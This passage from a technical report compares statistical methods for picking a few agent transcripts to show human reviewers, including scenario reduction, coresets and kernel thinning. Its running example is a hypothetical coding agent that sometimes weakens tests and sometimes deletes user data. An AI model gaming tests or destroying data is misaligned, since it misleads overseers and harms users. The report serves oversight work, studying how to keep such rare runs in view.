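r · √((n − m)/(n − 1)).

For n = 10,000 and m = 10, the factor is 0.9995. A single composite at the centre of the ball already guarantees a factor of 1, so the other nine improve the guarantee by only 0.05%. Guaranteeing half the radius would take about 7,500 examples.

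This is the worst case, which for type 2 occurs when all runs are equally far from one another, about 1.41 radii apart. Whichever ten real runs the selector shows, each unshown run is then farther from its representative than from the centre of the pool. All selections of ten are equally good, so an optimal algorithm does no better than a random draw.

Random points in many dimensions resemble such a pool. They tend to lie near the surface of the ball and almost at right angles to one another, so all the distances between them are similar. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues prove that the type 2 distance for such data gets arbitrarily close to the limit as the dimension grows. In their simulations with 100 points, it moved towards the limit as the number of dimensions rose from 25 to 100. Text embeddings commonly have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

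Embeddings are not random, though, and how the runs are spread matters more than the number of coordinates. If the agent does ten distinct things, and runs of the same kind are nearly identical, one example of each kind gives a tiny transport distance in any number of dimensions. The six runs on a line would be just as easy to represent if that line were in a thousand-dimensional space.

A selector can check for such structure before choosing any examples. Ten points can differ along at most nine independent directions, so they can't capture variation along any others. Principal component analysis finds the nine directions that account for the most variation in the pool. If they account for a share v of it, the type 2 distance of any ten examples is at least √(1 − v) times the pool's spread, meaning the root mean square distance from the pool's average. Even if v is 60%, the distance is at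 least 63% of the spread.

The fairly simple structure of the electricity data helps with reduction. Each scenario has 168 hourly values, but six three-way choices determine all of them. Dupačová and colleagues measured the distance left after reduction as a percentage of the distance left by the best single scenario. It was 48–52% with ten of the 729 scenarios and 32–34% with fifty. Ten examples therefore removed only about half of the distance left by the best single one, even though these data were far more orderly than a pool of transcripts is likely to be.

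Adding examples reduces the transport distance slowly when the data vary along many dimensions. Henrion and Römisch (2018), in *Problem-based optimal scenario generation and reduction in stochastic programming*, cite a classical result for points spread smoothly across s dimensions. For large enough selections, the distance can't shrink faster than the number of examples to the power −1/s. At that rate, halving the distance takes twice as many examples in one dimension, 64 times as many in six and 1,024 times in ten. This may help explain why Ayyad and colleagues did only slightly better than random draws within groups when they chose benchmark tasks by their embeddings.

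The selector can also create a low-dimensional structure by comparing runs on a short list of traits. Sangadiev and colleagues describe a similar approach in power analysis, where a study summarised each electricity series by seven features, such as its mean and standard deviation, before clustering. If we compare the coding agent's runs only on which of the four behaviours (A to D) they show, the pool collapses to four points. One example of each behaviour, weighted by that behaviour's share of the pool, then gives a transport distance of zero. But this distance does not measure how well the examples represent any other feature of the runs, such as whether the agent's fixes are readable.

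When nobody knows how much structure a pool has, it may help to fix a tolerance for the transport distance instead of the number of examples. Gröwe-Kuska and colleagues describe a version of scenario reduction that deletes as many scenarios as possible while the distance stays within the tolerance. If a tolerance that the reviewer considers reasonable leaves 400 trajectories, no choice of ten will be faithful within that tolerance.

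### From a small distance to a nearly correct answer

A small transport distance is useful because of what it implies about the reviewer's questions. Suppose a question assigns a number f(i) to each run, such as its cost, and the reviewer wants the average over the pool. Suppose also that f changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that |f(i) − f(j)| ≤ L · d(i, j) for any two runs. Then the weighted average over the selection satisfies

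|Σ_i p_i f(i) − Σ_j q_j f(j)| ≤ L · W.

The average changes by at most L · W because moving an amount π_ij from run i to example j changes it by at most π_ij · L · d(i, j), and W is the smallest possible total of π_ij · d(i, j) over all the moves.

Suppose each run's position is the number of minutes a person spent correcting it, so that L = 1. The average over the pool is 6 minutes. The examples at 1 and 11 give exactly 6, while the greedy choice of 2 and 11 gives 6.5, an error of 0.5 against a limit of 5/6. The error can be larger for other questions. For example, let f be the distance from each run to the nearer of the examples at 1 and 11. Its average is 4/6 over the pool and 0 over those two examples, so the error is 4/6, which equals the limit for that selection. No smaller limit could therefore hold for every question with L = 1.

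The same reasoning applies to decisions. *Stability of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs Under Problem-Dependent Costs* (2026) states the classical result that the lowest achievable cost differs by at most L · W between the full distribution and the reduced one. The decision that looks best in the selection therefore costs at most 2 · L · W more than the truly best decision, because its own cost may look too low by up to L · W and the best decision's cost too high by up to the same amount. If three premises hold, this proves the most demanding kind of faithfulness from the start of the report, that the reviewer decides as they would after reading everything.

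One premise is that the question is smooth, meaning that similar runs have similar answers. This is natural in power planning, because slightly higher demand costs slightly more to meet. But for many questions about agents, the answer can change sharply between similar runs. The runs in the deletion pair are 0.05 apart in edit distance on full commands, but the answer to "did the agent destroy data?" goes from 0 to 1, so L is at least 1/0.05 = 20. Since a share can't be wrong by more than 1, the guarantee is useful only if runs are on average less than 0.05 from their nearest example, which means that they match it almost command for command.

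Counts are smoother. One edit changes the number of times the agent ran the tests by at most one, so L = 1 if the selector uses edit distance without dividing by length. But if trajectories are on average 12 edits from their examples, the average number of test runs estimated from the selection could be off by as much as 12, which is a weak guarantee when trajectories have twenty actions.

A random draw works even for questions that aren't smooth. For any yes-or-no question, the share of yes answers among ten random trajectories has a standard deviation of at most 16 percentage points, whatever the dimension of the embedding. The transport guarantee has the advantage of holding with certainty, and for all sufficiently smooth questions at once. But for ten transcripts compared by a text embedding, W will often be so large that the guarantee is less informative than the random draw.

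Henrion and Römisch mention another family of distances, meant for yes-or-no conditions. These distances compare the probabilities that two distributions give to a stated list of events, and they don't require smoothness. For the coding agent, the distance could be the largest error in the share of any of the four behaviours. Showing a deletion gained almost nothing by that measure.

The guarantee also holds only if the reviewer uses the weights. The four examples with a transport distance of zero are a perfect selection only for someone who counts the deletion as 0.2% of the pool. Someone who gives all four equal weight will conclude that the agent deletes data in a quarter of its runs. Experiments would have to show whether readers use the weights, but a cautious selector can plan for readers who don't. Dupačová and colleagues note that a user may want equal weights in the reduced set.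 With ten examples, each must represent exactly 1,000 runs. The selector can no longer assign every run to its nearest example, so the transport distance rises, and finding out by how much requires solving the full shipping problem. But the guarantee then holds for a reader who treats the examples as equally common.

Finally, somebody has to choose the distance in advance, and that choice determines which questions the guarantee covers. The reviewer need not name each question, because the guarantee holds for every smooth one, but smoothness depends on the distance. If the distance leaves out what the agent told the user, no finite L exists for the question "was the agent honest about what it did?" Stochastic programming avoids this difficulty because the model is specified before the distance is chosen. According to the GAMS documentation, users can specify how many decision stages their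 model has and where the random quantities enter it, and the software uses this information to choose the distance. Reviewers, however, often discover what they want to know while reading, and by the fourth transcript they may have a question that nobody considered when choosing the distance. The selector should then choose again with a new distance, since the old weights guarantee nothing about the new question.

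### Choosing examples by their effect on the decision

Henrion and Römisch argue that general-purpose distances are too demanding because they are designed to keep the answers to a huge class of questions accurate, when the user needs only the expected cost of each available decision. The resulting estimates are coarse and essentially unrelated to the user's problem. Henrion and Römisch instead measure the gap between two distributions by the largest error in the expected cost of any decision. *Stable optimisation-based scenario generation via game theoretic approach* (Bounitsis, Papageorgiou and Charitopoulos, 2023) describes a compromise by Li and Floudas, who keep the transport distance but also match the best, worst and expected outcomes of the user's problem.

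*Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (Werner, Morales and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct recent version. In its problem, an operator decides which power plants to switch on before knowing how much wind there will be, then adjusts their output once the wind is known. The method keeps the shipping problem but replaces d(i, j) with regret, the extra cost of having planned for scenario j when scenario i happens. Regret need not be symmetric. Planning for wind and getting a calm day may cause blackouts, while the opposite mistake wastes some fuel.

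Werner and colleagues prove that the first scenario that forward selection picks with this cost function is the best single scenario to plan for. They also compared regret with four other cost functions, one based on the wind data alone and three that also use information about the decision. On a network with 300 nodes and 1,000 wind scenarios, the plan based on one scenario chosen using regret cost on average 2.4% more than the best plan, and the plan based on five cost 0.4% more. The more usual cost functions often needed 25 or more scenarios to match regret's result with five.

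For example, suppose the reviewer can deploy the coding agent with full permissions, deploy it without permission to delete files, or reject it. The table gives invented losses per run, in hours of work.

| Decision | A: fixes the bug | B: admits failure | C: weakens a test | D: deletes user data | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full permissions | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.37 |
| No permission to delete | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
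| Reject | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the permission to delete is the best decision for the pool as a whole. Suppose the reviewer sees one run and makes the best decision for that run. After an A or a B they grant full permissions, with an average regret of 2.1 hours per run. After a C they reject the agent, with a regret of 2.7 hours. After a D they remove the permission, with a regret of 0.6 hours. The best single example is therefore a D, which contains a deletion, although 99.8% of runs contain none. If the reviewer can see two runs, forward selection adds an A with a weight of 99.8%, and the best decision for the weighted pair is still to remove the permission.

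The result depends on the numbers in the table. If a deletion were counted as a loss of less than 251 hours, full permissions would be the best decision for the pool and the first example would be an A or a B. The reviewer must therefore say how bad each outcome is before a selector that works by regret can choose any examples.

The method also needs a loss for every run under every decision, and these losses are harder to obtain for an agent than for a power plan. Computing what a plan costs in one wind scenario is routine, though Werner and colleagues still had to solve 1,000 integer programs and 999,000 linear ones, which took 45 minutes on 192 processor cores. For the agent, 10,000 runs and three decisions require 30,000 losses, and no solver can produce them. Some are counterfactual. If the agent had lacked permission to delete files, it might have stopped and asked, or it might have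 overwritten them instead. Finding out would require rerunning it from that point under the new restriction.

The procedure is also somewhat circular. A reviewer with three options and a complete table of losses can decide by computing three averages, without reading any examples. Power planners have a harder problem, because even when they know the cost of each plan in each scenario, they still have to find the best plan among an enormous number. So for deployment decisions, this kind of selection makes sense mainly when the losses are rough estimates, perhaps from a language model, and people read the examples to check them.

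Werner and colleagues have a variant that needs less computation and would suit this use. It shortlists 50 scenarios with a simpler cost function from earlier work by Morales and others, then computes regrets only within the shortlist. On the large network this needed 66 times less solver work, and the plans were practically as good. The simpler function fixes the plan that would be best for the average scenario and compares scenarios by what they would cost under it. For the agent, the fixed plan could be to grant full permissions. A scanner would estimate the harm in each run under that plan, which takes 10,000 estimates instead of 30,000. The selector would then compare runs on that single number. With the losses in the table, forward selection would pick an A and then a D.

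People could then judge each of the 50 shortlisted runs under all three decisions, which is 150 judgements. Werner and colleagues report Bruninx and Delarue's objection that the simpler function can lead to overly cautious decisions, because extreme scenarios look so costly under a fixed plan. A safety reviewer may accept that bias. A more serious problem is that a deletion the scanner scores as harmless will probably never reach the shortlist, and computing regrets afterwards can't recover it.

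## Coresets and kernel methods: small subsets that answer many questions

Transport distance covers every smooth question at once, but for ten transcripts its guarantee is often too weak to use. Regret covers a single decision and requires a loss for every run. Computer scientists who compress large datasets use an approach between these two. They fix a class of questions, then look for a small weighted subset, called a coreset, that gives nearly the same answer as the full data to every question in the class.

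### One question or a whole class

Suppose a question q assigns each run i a non-negative number f(i, q), and its answer is the total over the pool, F(q) = Σ_i f(i, q). A selection whose example j has weight w_j is a strong coreset if, for every question q in the class,

(1 − ε) F(q) ≤ Σ_j w_j f(j, q) ≤ (1 + ε) F(q).

The number ε is the relative error allowed, such as 0.1 for 10%. In this section, weights are numbers of runs, so an example with a weight of 800 stands for 800 of the 10,000 runs.

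It is easy to guarantee an accurate answer to one question. If an agent's 10,000 runs cost $2 on average and one of them cost exactly $2, giving that run a weight of 10,000 yields the exact total cost. But that run can't be used to estimate how often the agent deletes data. Getting many answers right with the same few examples is harder.

Because the error is relative, a coreset cannot leave out a rare behaviour if any question in the class is about it. If the coding agent made 20 deletions, an answer within 10% must lie between 18 and 22. A selection with no deletions gives an answer of 0, which is wrong by 100%.

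For the same reason, the class can't include every yes-or-no question. One such question is "is this run number 4,417?", whose true total is 1. Any selection that omits run 4,417 gives a total of 0, so the only strong coreset for the class of all yes-or-no questions is the whole pool.

The class with the best-known bounds comes from clustering. A reviewer might describe the agent by k reference behaviours, called centres, such as "it fixes the bug in a few steps, or it fails and says so", and then measure how far the runs lie, in total, from their nearest centres. A low total means the description leaves little out. The k-median version, familiar from scenario reduction, adds up the distances, and the k-means version adds up their squares. In *Sensitivity Sampling with Predictions for k-Means Clustering*, Boldrin and Vandin (2026) define a strong coreset as one that preserves the k-means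 total for every possible set of k centres.

This is useful for reviewers who discover their questions while reading, because a coreset for two centres remains valid for any pair of reference behaviours they think of later. But it is valid only for questions defined by the distance, so it can't be relied on to estimate the share of runs that delete data.

### Drawing influential runs more often

The usual way to build a coreset is sensitivity sampling, which draws runs at random but favours those that could greatly affect the answer to some question. Suppose that 99 out of 100 runs destroyed no work and one destroyed 100 hours of work. The answer to each question is the total distance from these 100 values to a single centre c, which is 99|c| + |100 − c|.

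A run's sensitivity is the largest share of the total that it accounts for under any question in the class. With the centre at 0, the outlier accounts for the entire total, so its sensitivity is 1. Each of the other runs has its largest share when the centre is at 100. It then contributes 100 to a total of 9,900, so its sensitivity is 1/99. The sensitivities add up to 2.

The algorithm draws each run with probability equal to its sensitivity divided by this sum. That gives the outlier a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/100, and each other run a probability of 1/198. To compensate, the algorithm gives each drawn run a weight of 1 divided by the product of the number of draws and the run's probability. With ten draws, the outlier gets a weight of 0.2 each time it is drawn, and any other run gets 19.8.

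Ten such draws miss the outlier about once in a thousand attempts, while ten different runs drawn uniformly miss it 90% of the time. If the outlier is drawn five times, the weights add up to 1 for the outlier and 99 for the rest, which are the correct totals. If it is drawn four or six times, no answer is off by more than 20%. The chance of drawing it four, five or six times is 66%. If it is drawn three times, the weights add up to 139 instead of 100, because their total matches the size of the pool only on average.

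A reviewer doesn't need to read the same outlier five times. Two examples, with weights of 1 and 99, are enough to answer every question in this class exactly. The random draws only help find good examples when the structure of the pool is less obvious.

Carmel, Krauthgamer and Petruschka (2026) point out in *Optimal Stable Coresets for Geometric Median via Uniform Sampling* that a strong coreset must include even a single very distant point, so building one requires scanning the whole pool. They study a weaker guarantee, the stable coreset, which uniform draws can meet. If one centre looks nearly as good as another on a stable coreset, it is nearly as good on the pool. In the example, ten runs at 0 give a total distance of 0 for a centre at 0 and 500 for a centre at 50. The true totals are 100 and 5,000. Both estimates are too low, and the first misses all the damage, but the ranking is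 correct. Ten random transcripts can therefore be a reasonable guide to which of two descriptions better fits the typical run, even when they badly underestimate the total harm.

Even this guarantee needs a large sample. Carmel and colleagues prove that it holds for one centre with probability at least 4/5 when the sample size is proportional to 1/ε² times a logarithmic factor. If one centre's error on the sample is at most 1 + ε times another's, its error on the full data is then at most 1 + 17ε times the other's. Keeping that second ratio below 2 requires ε below 1/17, which makes 1/ε² more than 289 before the logarithmic factor. With several centres, uniform sampling can also miss small clusters entirely.

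For the coding agent, suppose the four questions in the class are how many runs show each of the behaviours A, B, C and D. Each of the 20 deletions accounts for 1/20 of one answer, and each of the 8,200 fixes for 1/8,200 of another. The sensitivities within each behaviour add up to 1, so each behaviour gets a quarter of the draws on average. Ten draws now have a 5.6% chance of including no deletions, compared with 98% for ten uniform draws. Each drawn deletion stands for 8 runs, and each drawn fix for 3,280.

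The selection will usually contain a deletion, but the estimate of how many deletions there are is still poor, with a standard deviation of 55% of the true number. As with regret, somebody must label all 10,000 runs first, so the examples are useful mainly for checking the labels.

Clustering questions don't need labels, but exact sensitivities would require checking infinitely many sets of centres. Bansal, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Sampling for k-Means*, use a rough clustering of the pool instead. Let C be the cluster that run p belongs to, let |C| be its size, and let "cost" mean squared distance to the nearest rough centre, added up where it refers to a group of runs. The probability of drawing p is

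¼ × [ 1/(k·|C|) + cost(p)/(k·cost(C)) + cost(p)/cost(pool) + (cost(C)/|C|)/cost(pool) ].

The first term gives every cluster the same chance, however small it is, and the second favours unusual runs within a cluster. The third favours runs that are far from their centre relative to the whole pool, and the fourth favours runs in loose clusters. Unless all the runs in a cluster are identical, the first two terms alone give that cluster at least a 1/(2k) chance on each draw. If the rough clustering separates the coding agent's four behaviours, each draw has at least a one in eight chance of being a deletion, and ten draws will include one at least 74% of the time. If the distance puts the deletions among the fixes, as most of the distances did with the deletion pair, that advantage largely disappears.

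Boldrin and Vandin save time by reusing the centres from an earlier dataset. Speed hardly matters for 10,000 runs, but the idea would suit a developer who tests one version of an agent after another. Their proof assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution, which may not hold for a new version of an agent. Even then, a behaviour that the old version never showed is likely to lie far from all the old centres, so the formula would give it a higher chance of selection.

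### How many examples a coreset needs

*Sets Clustering* (2020) explains that the number of draws needed grows with the sum of the sensitivities and with the complexity of the class of questions. *Nearly Optimal Dynamic k-Means Clustering for High-Dimensional Data* (2018) gives a version for clustering, where the number is roughly that sum divided by ε², times logarithmic factors. The sum of the sensitivities was 2 for the outlier example and 4 for the four behaviours, and it would be 10,000 for the class of all yes-or-no questions.

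Theorists have worked on the exact sizes for two decades. The table gives their formulas and the values for errors of 10% and 30%. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the values are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Questions covered | Size of coreset | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to one centre, on a line | 1/√ε | 3 | 2 |
| Distances to the nearest of two centres, on a line | k/ε | 20 | 7 |
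| Distances to one centre, in many dimensions | 1/ε² | 100 | 11 |
| Squared distances to the nearest of four centres, clear clusters | k/ε² | 400 | 44 |
| Squared distances to the nearest of four centres, any pool | (k/ε²) · min(√k, 1/ε²) | 800 | 89 |

The size in the last row is optimal, and Boldrin and Vandin describe the question as closed. Bansal and colleagues show that sensitivity sampling achieves this size, and that the same algorithm automatically needs fewer draws when the pool has clear clusters. For such pools, they also show that k/ε² is the best possible size for selections of real runs with non-negative weights. For k-median, the worst-case upper bound still exceeds the lower bound of k/ε² by a factor of k^(1/3) or 1/ε, whichever is smaller.

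Such lower bounds describe the hardest pools. *On Coresets for Clustering in Small Dimensional Euclidean Spaces* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a hard case for k-median in which all points are equally far apart, as in the worst case for scenario reduction.

When each run is a single number, such as its cost, ten examples can be enough. The construction that Huang and colleagues refine sorts the runs, cuts them into consecutive buckets and replaces each bucket with its average. If a centre lies to one side of a bucket, the average gives the bucket's total distance to that centre exactly, because runs farther from the centre than the average offset those that are closer. Errors arise only in the few buckets that contain a centre or span the boundary between runs nearest to one centre and runs nearest to another. But the averages are not real runs, and a chart of all 10,000 numbers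 would serve the reviewer better than ten examples.

Trajectories compared by edit distance don't lie in ordinary Euclidean space, so they need a different bound. Prabhu, Schwiegelshohn and Shyam (2026), in *Approximation Preserving Coresets*, prove that for n points with any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, a strong k-means coreset needs a number of examples proportional to k·ln(n)/ε² in the worst case. With one centre (k = 1), 10,000 runs (n = 10,000) and a 10% error (ε = 0.1), that expression is about 920.

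In practice, fewer points seem to be enough than these bounds require. Prabhu and colleagues note that in experiments, a number of points proportional to k often preserves clustering costs quite accurately. They suggest this is because people evaluate only good sets of centres, while a strong coreset must also be accurate for very poor ones. If the selection has to preserve only the quality of the solutions that a clustering algorithm finds, about k/ε³ points suffice. This is lower than the worst-case bound in the table only when k is large. With four centres and a 10% error, it gives 4,000 points, compared with 800 from the table's bound.

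Prabhu and colleagues also consider a fixed list of N sets of centres. The number of draws then grows as (k·log k + log N)/ε², so lengthening the list adds few draws. The same is true of plain random draws for any list of yes-or-no questions, if the reviewer accepts an error in percentage points instead of a relative one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random draws, answering one question to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 185 random runs. Twenty questions take 335 runs, and a thousand take 530. With only ten runs, the error bound for all twenty answers is 58 points at the same confidence.

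### Matching averages with a kernel

A kernel, a function K(i, j) that scores how similar two runs are, can also define the class of questions. Weighted sums of the similarities to particular runs, with positive or negative weights, form a large family of smooth functions, and the kernel defines a size for each one. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap between a function's average over the pool and its average over the selection, among functions of size at most 1.

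That largest gap can be computed exactly. Its square, MMD², is the average similarity between two runs in the pool, minus twice the average similarity between a run in the pool and an example, plus the average similarity between two examples. These averages include each run's similarity to itself. A selection scores well if its examples resemble the pool without resembling one another too much.

The simplest kernel for the coding agent gives two runs a similarity of 1 if they show the same behaviour and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared errors in the four behaviours' shares. The best ten equally weighted examples are eight A's, one B and one C, with an MMD of 0.063. This set contains no deletions, but their absence adds almost nothing to the MMD. For ten runs drawn at random, the root mean square MMD is 0.18.

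Kernel herding builds such a selection one run at a time. It scores each candidate by taking its average similarity to the pool and subtracting its total similarity to the examples already chosen, divided by one more than the number chosen. It then adds the candidate with the highest score. With the simple kernel, herding picks three A's, a B, four more A's, a C and a final A, which are the best ten.

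Herding's guarantee depends on the kernel. If a finite list of features determines the similarity, as the four behaviours do here, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m for m examples, so ten times as many examples give a tenth of the error. For richer kernels, such as the Gaussian, *Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) reports that the best known guarantee for herding is only 1/√m, which is the same rate as for random draws.

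Their own method, kernel thinning, does better in theory. It splits the pool in half by taking the runs in pairs and sending one of each pair to each half. The choice is random but weighted towards the assignment that corrects the imbalance left by earlier pairs. If the first half has too many long runs so far, for example, the longer run of the next pair will probably go to the second. The algorithm then splits each half the same way, and after seven rounds 10,000 runs have become 128 candidate selections of 78 runs each. A final stage adds an ordinary selection, such as a random one, to the candidates and keeps whichever candidate has the lowest MMD. It then replaces each chosen run in turn with whichever run in the pool lowers the MMD most.

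Thinning can reduce a pool of n runs to √n equally weighted examples with an error of about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the dimension. The same number of random draws has an error of about n^(−1/4). For 10,000 runs, thinning gives 100 examples with an error of order 0.01, compared with 0.1 for 100 random draws. The full pool also has an error of order 0.01 as a sample of the agent's behaviour, so the 100 examples represent that behaviour almost as well as all 10,000 runs.

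The advantage over random draws may vanish for text embeddings. Dwivedi and Mackey cite a lower bound by Phillips and Tai for common kernels, including the Gaussian. For some distributions in d dimensions, any choice of m examples has an error at least on the order of √d/m or 1/√m, whichever is smaller. With 100 examples, the two are equal at 100 dimensions. Most text embeddings have more dimensions than that, which makes the bound 1/√m, the same order as the error of random draws, so any advantage again depends on the pool having a simple structure.

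The guarantee also assumes that the input is "oblivious", meaning that it does not depend on the algorithm's random choices. A pool recorded in advance meets this condition unless somebody can see the random numbers and then add, remove or reorder runs. The developer should therefore finalise the pool and its order before anyone generates the random numbers.

### Biased pools and smaller weighted sets

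Thinning reproduces whatever bias the pool has. In *Debiased Distribution Compression*, Li, Dwivedi and Mackey (2024) correct for this by reweighting the points to approximate the target distribution before thinning them. Their method again needs about √n equally weighted examples for an error of about 1/√n.

However, correcting an unknown bias requires outside knowledge of the right distribution. Li and colleagues use a kernel whose average under that distribution is known, typically from a formula for the distribution's density. Nobody has such a formula for how an agent behaves in deployment, but a developer may know something simpler, such as how often customers are pushy. If pushy customers make up 5% of the test runs and 20% of real conversations, each run with a pushy customer should count four times and each of the others 0.84 times. This reweighting only works if the pool includes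 some runs with pushy customers.

Li and colleagues also show that far fewer examples can match this accuracy if they carry unequal weights, since the number needed then grows like a power of log n instead of √n. In *Coreset selection for the Sinkhorn divergence and generic smooth divergences*, Kokot and Luedtke (2025) get a similar result for the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of transport distance. It penalises shipping plans that are too concentrated, which spreads each run's probability over several examples. They note that for plain transport distance, no compression method can beat a random sample as the pool grows. For the smoothed version, slightly more than (ln n)^d weighted examples in d dimensions are almost as accurate as the full data.

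These results describe what happens as pools become very large. For a pool of 10,000 runs, (ln n)^d is 85 in two dimensions, 781 in three, and about 66,000 in five, which is more than the pool contains. So the theory supports very small weighted sets only when a few numbers describe each run. Kokot and Luedtke advise against choosing the set's size from such rates and recommend fixing an error tolerance instead, as some versions of scenario reduction do.

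### Showing what the typical examples leave out

Most of this work aims to save computing time, but one well-known method is designed for human readers. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical examples alone rarely convey a complex dataset. In their slides, they add that people tend to over-generalise from examples. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore shows both prototypes and criticisms. The prototypes are typical cases, which a greedy search picks to make the MMD small. The criticisms are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

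To find criticisms, the method computes a witness value for each case, which is its average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means the prototypes under-represent cases like this one, and a large negative value means they over-represent them. The method picks cases with values far from zero and gives a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another.

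Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a small pilot with photographs of animals. Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on the paper reproduce the details. Each question showed examples from six related groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked participants to assign a new photograph to one of those groups. Four men answered 21 questions each, including three for practice, and the researchers rotated four kinds of display among them.

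| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| The same number of random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

Participants who saw everything did no better than those who saw a random sample, which supports choosing examples carefully. But four people (three, according to the researchers' own slides) are too few to establish much, and with standard deviations of 20 to 41 percentage points, the gap between the first two rows could easily be chance. The task also differs from a reviewer's. Recognising a kit fox requires knowing what the groups look like, while judging an agent also requires knowing how common each behaviour is. A display that helps people recognise groups might make them worse at judging an agent if they take the criticisms for ordinary cases.

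MMD-critic's criticisms are better at revealing a medium-sized group that the prototypes neglect than at revealing dangerous outliers. With the simple kernel and the ten runs that herding chose, the witness value is −0.052 for a weakened test, 0.03 for an honest failure, 0.02 for a fix and 0.002 for a deletion. The first criticism would be another weakened test, which has the largest absolute value because one weakened test in ten runs over-represents that group. The bonus for variety would bring in a deletion, but only as the fourth criticism. With other kernels, a run that resembles nothing else in a pool of 10,000 has a witness value of about 0.0001.

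Its mathematical guarantee is weak too, although the method may still choose good examples. Under certain conditions, greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of its objective. According to Jitkrittum's slides, one sufficient condition is that the similarity between any two different cases is below roughly 1/n³ of a case's similarity to itself. To meet it with 10,000 runs, that fraction would have to be below about one in a trillion, so the runs would have to be almost completely unrelated. Dwivedi and Mackey add that the resulting bound on MMD usually doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow.

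### With only ten places

At ten examples, the best theoretical guarantee for a general kernel is close to that of a random draw. *Distribution Compression in Near-Linear Time* (Shetty, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) gives explicit constants for the splitting stage of kernel thinning. For one question chosen in advance, a pool of 10,000 runs and a kernel with a maximum of 1, its formula puts the scale of the error at 0.35 for ten examples, compared with 0.32 for random draws. Thinning has the lower figure from 13 examples, and at 100 its figure is 0.04, compared with 0.10 for random draws. A selector can still use kernel thinning to choose ten examples, because if the final stage starts with a random selection among its candidates, the result can't have a higher MMD than that selection.

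As with transport distance, guarantees that rely on unequal weights hold only if the reviewer applies those weights. Sensitivity sampling and the smallest MMD and Sinkhorn sets all rely on them. Random draws, herding and thinning weight every example equally, so their guarantees hold even if the reviewer just counts examples. Dwivedi and Mackey list easy visualisation among the advantages of equal weights.

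Ten examples can be accurate when the runs fall into a few kinds that the kernel can distinguish. The selector doesn't have to assume that they do, because MMD can be computed from only the pool and the selection. For the coding agent, the selector could report that the ten chosen runs have an MMD of 0.063, that ten random runs typically have 0.18, and that the kernel compares runs only by which of four behaviours each one shows.

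## Keeping rare and severe behaviour in the selection

The ten runs that herding chose for the coding agent matched the pool closely by MMD but contained no deletions. The algorithm worked as intended, but any measure that averages over the pool weights each behaviour by how common it is, so 20 deletions in 10,000 runs have almost no influence, however much harm they do.

### Why averages leave out the tail

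Suppose every deletion is at a distance of 1 from its nearest example. If the selector gives one of the ten places to a deletion that closely resembles the others, 0.2% of the pool moves closer by about 1, and the transport distance falls by about 0.002. Giving the place to another routine fix might bring the 8,200 fixes closer by only 0.01 on average, but they make up 82% of the pool, so the transport distance falls by 0.82 × 0.01 = 0.0082, about four times as much. The selector would choose the deletion only if deletions were more than 4.1 from their nearest example.

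MMD has the same problem. The MMD between the pool with and without the deletions is 0.002 times the MMD between the deletions and the other runs. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, the latter is at most √2, so removing the deletions changes the pool by less than 0.003. Ten random draws typically differ from the pool by up to 0.32, about a hundred times as much.

### Limiting the worst distance

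One remedy is to choose the k examples that minimise the largest distance from any run to its nearest example, instead of the average distance. This is called the k-centre problem. A single badly represented run then matters as much as 8,000 equally badly represented runs.

The usual algorithm is farthest-first selection, which *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers* (2026) credits to Gonzalez. It starts with any run and repeatedly adds the run farthest from all the examples chosen so far. When it finishes, the largest distance from any run to its nearest example, R, is at most twice the smallest possible with k examples. *Coresets for Continuous k-Center in Hyperbolic Space* (2026) sketches the proof. The k examples and the farthest unshown run make k + 1 runs, all at least R apart. For any other choice of k examples, two of these runs must share a nearest example, and by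 the triangle inequality that example is at least R/2 from one of them. Guaranteeing a factor below 2 is NP-hard, according to *Fair Range k-center* (2022), so no known efficient method does it.

On the line with runs at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, farthest-first selection starting from 1 adds 12, which leaves the run at 10 a distance of 2 from its example. The best pair, 1 and 11, leaves no run more than 1 away. If a corrupted log is added at 40, every optimal pair includes it, because otherwise it would be at least 28 away from the nearest example. That leaves one example for the other two groups, so some run is 10 away from it. The same would happen if each of the original six positions held a thousand runs.

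A pool of trajectories is likely to contain many such oddities, including crashed runs and agents stuck in loops, and farthest-first selection could fill all its places with them. *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) describes the same problem, that the farthest point is very likely to be an outlier. Its algorithm samples at random from the farthest points and allows a fixed number of outliers to go unrepresented. But a selector that allows 20 outliers may leave out the 20 deletions, which a safety reviewer needs to see.

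Farthest-first selection also depends on the distance measure. If the measure compares runs only by which of the four behaviours they show, four picks are enough to include one of each. If it is edit distance on full commands, a deletion may be only 0.05 from a harmless clean-up, so the algorithm will probably never pick the deletion.

### Merging everything outside the tail

Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace (2018), in *Problem-driven scenario generation*, base scenario selection on losses instead of distances. They study tail risk measures, such as conditional value-at-risk (the average loss in the worst 1% of cases), which depend only on the worst outcomes. Ordinary scenario methods spread their examples evenly over the distribution, so few land in the tail and estimates of tail risk are unstable.

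The outcomes in the worst 1%, or tail, depend on the decision. The risk region contains every outcome that falls in the tail for at least one available decision. Fairbrother and colleagues prove that changing the distribution outside this region does not affect the tail risk of any decision, as long as no probability moves into the region. A single example can therefore represent all the outcomes outside the region.

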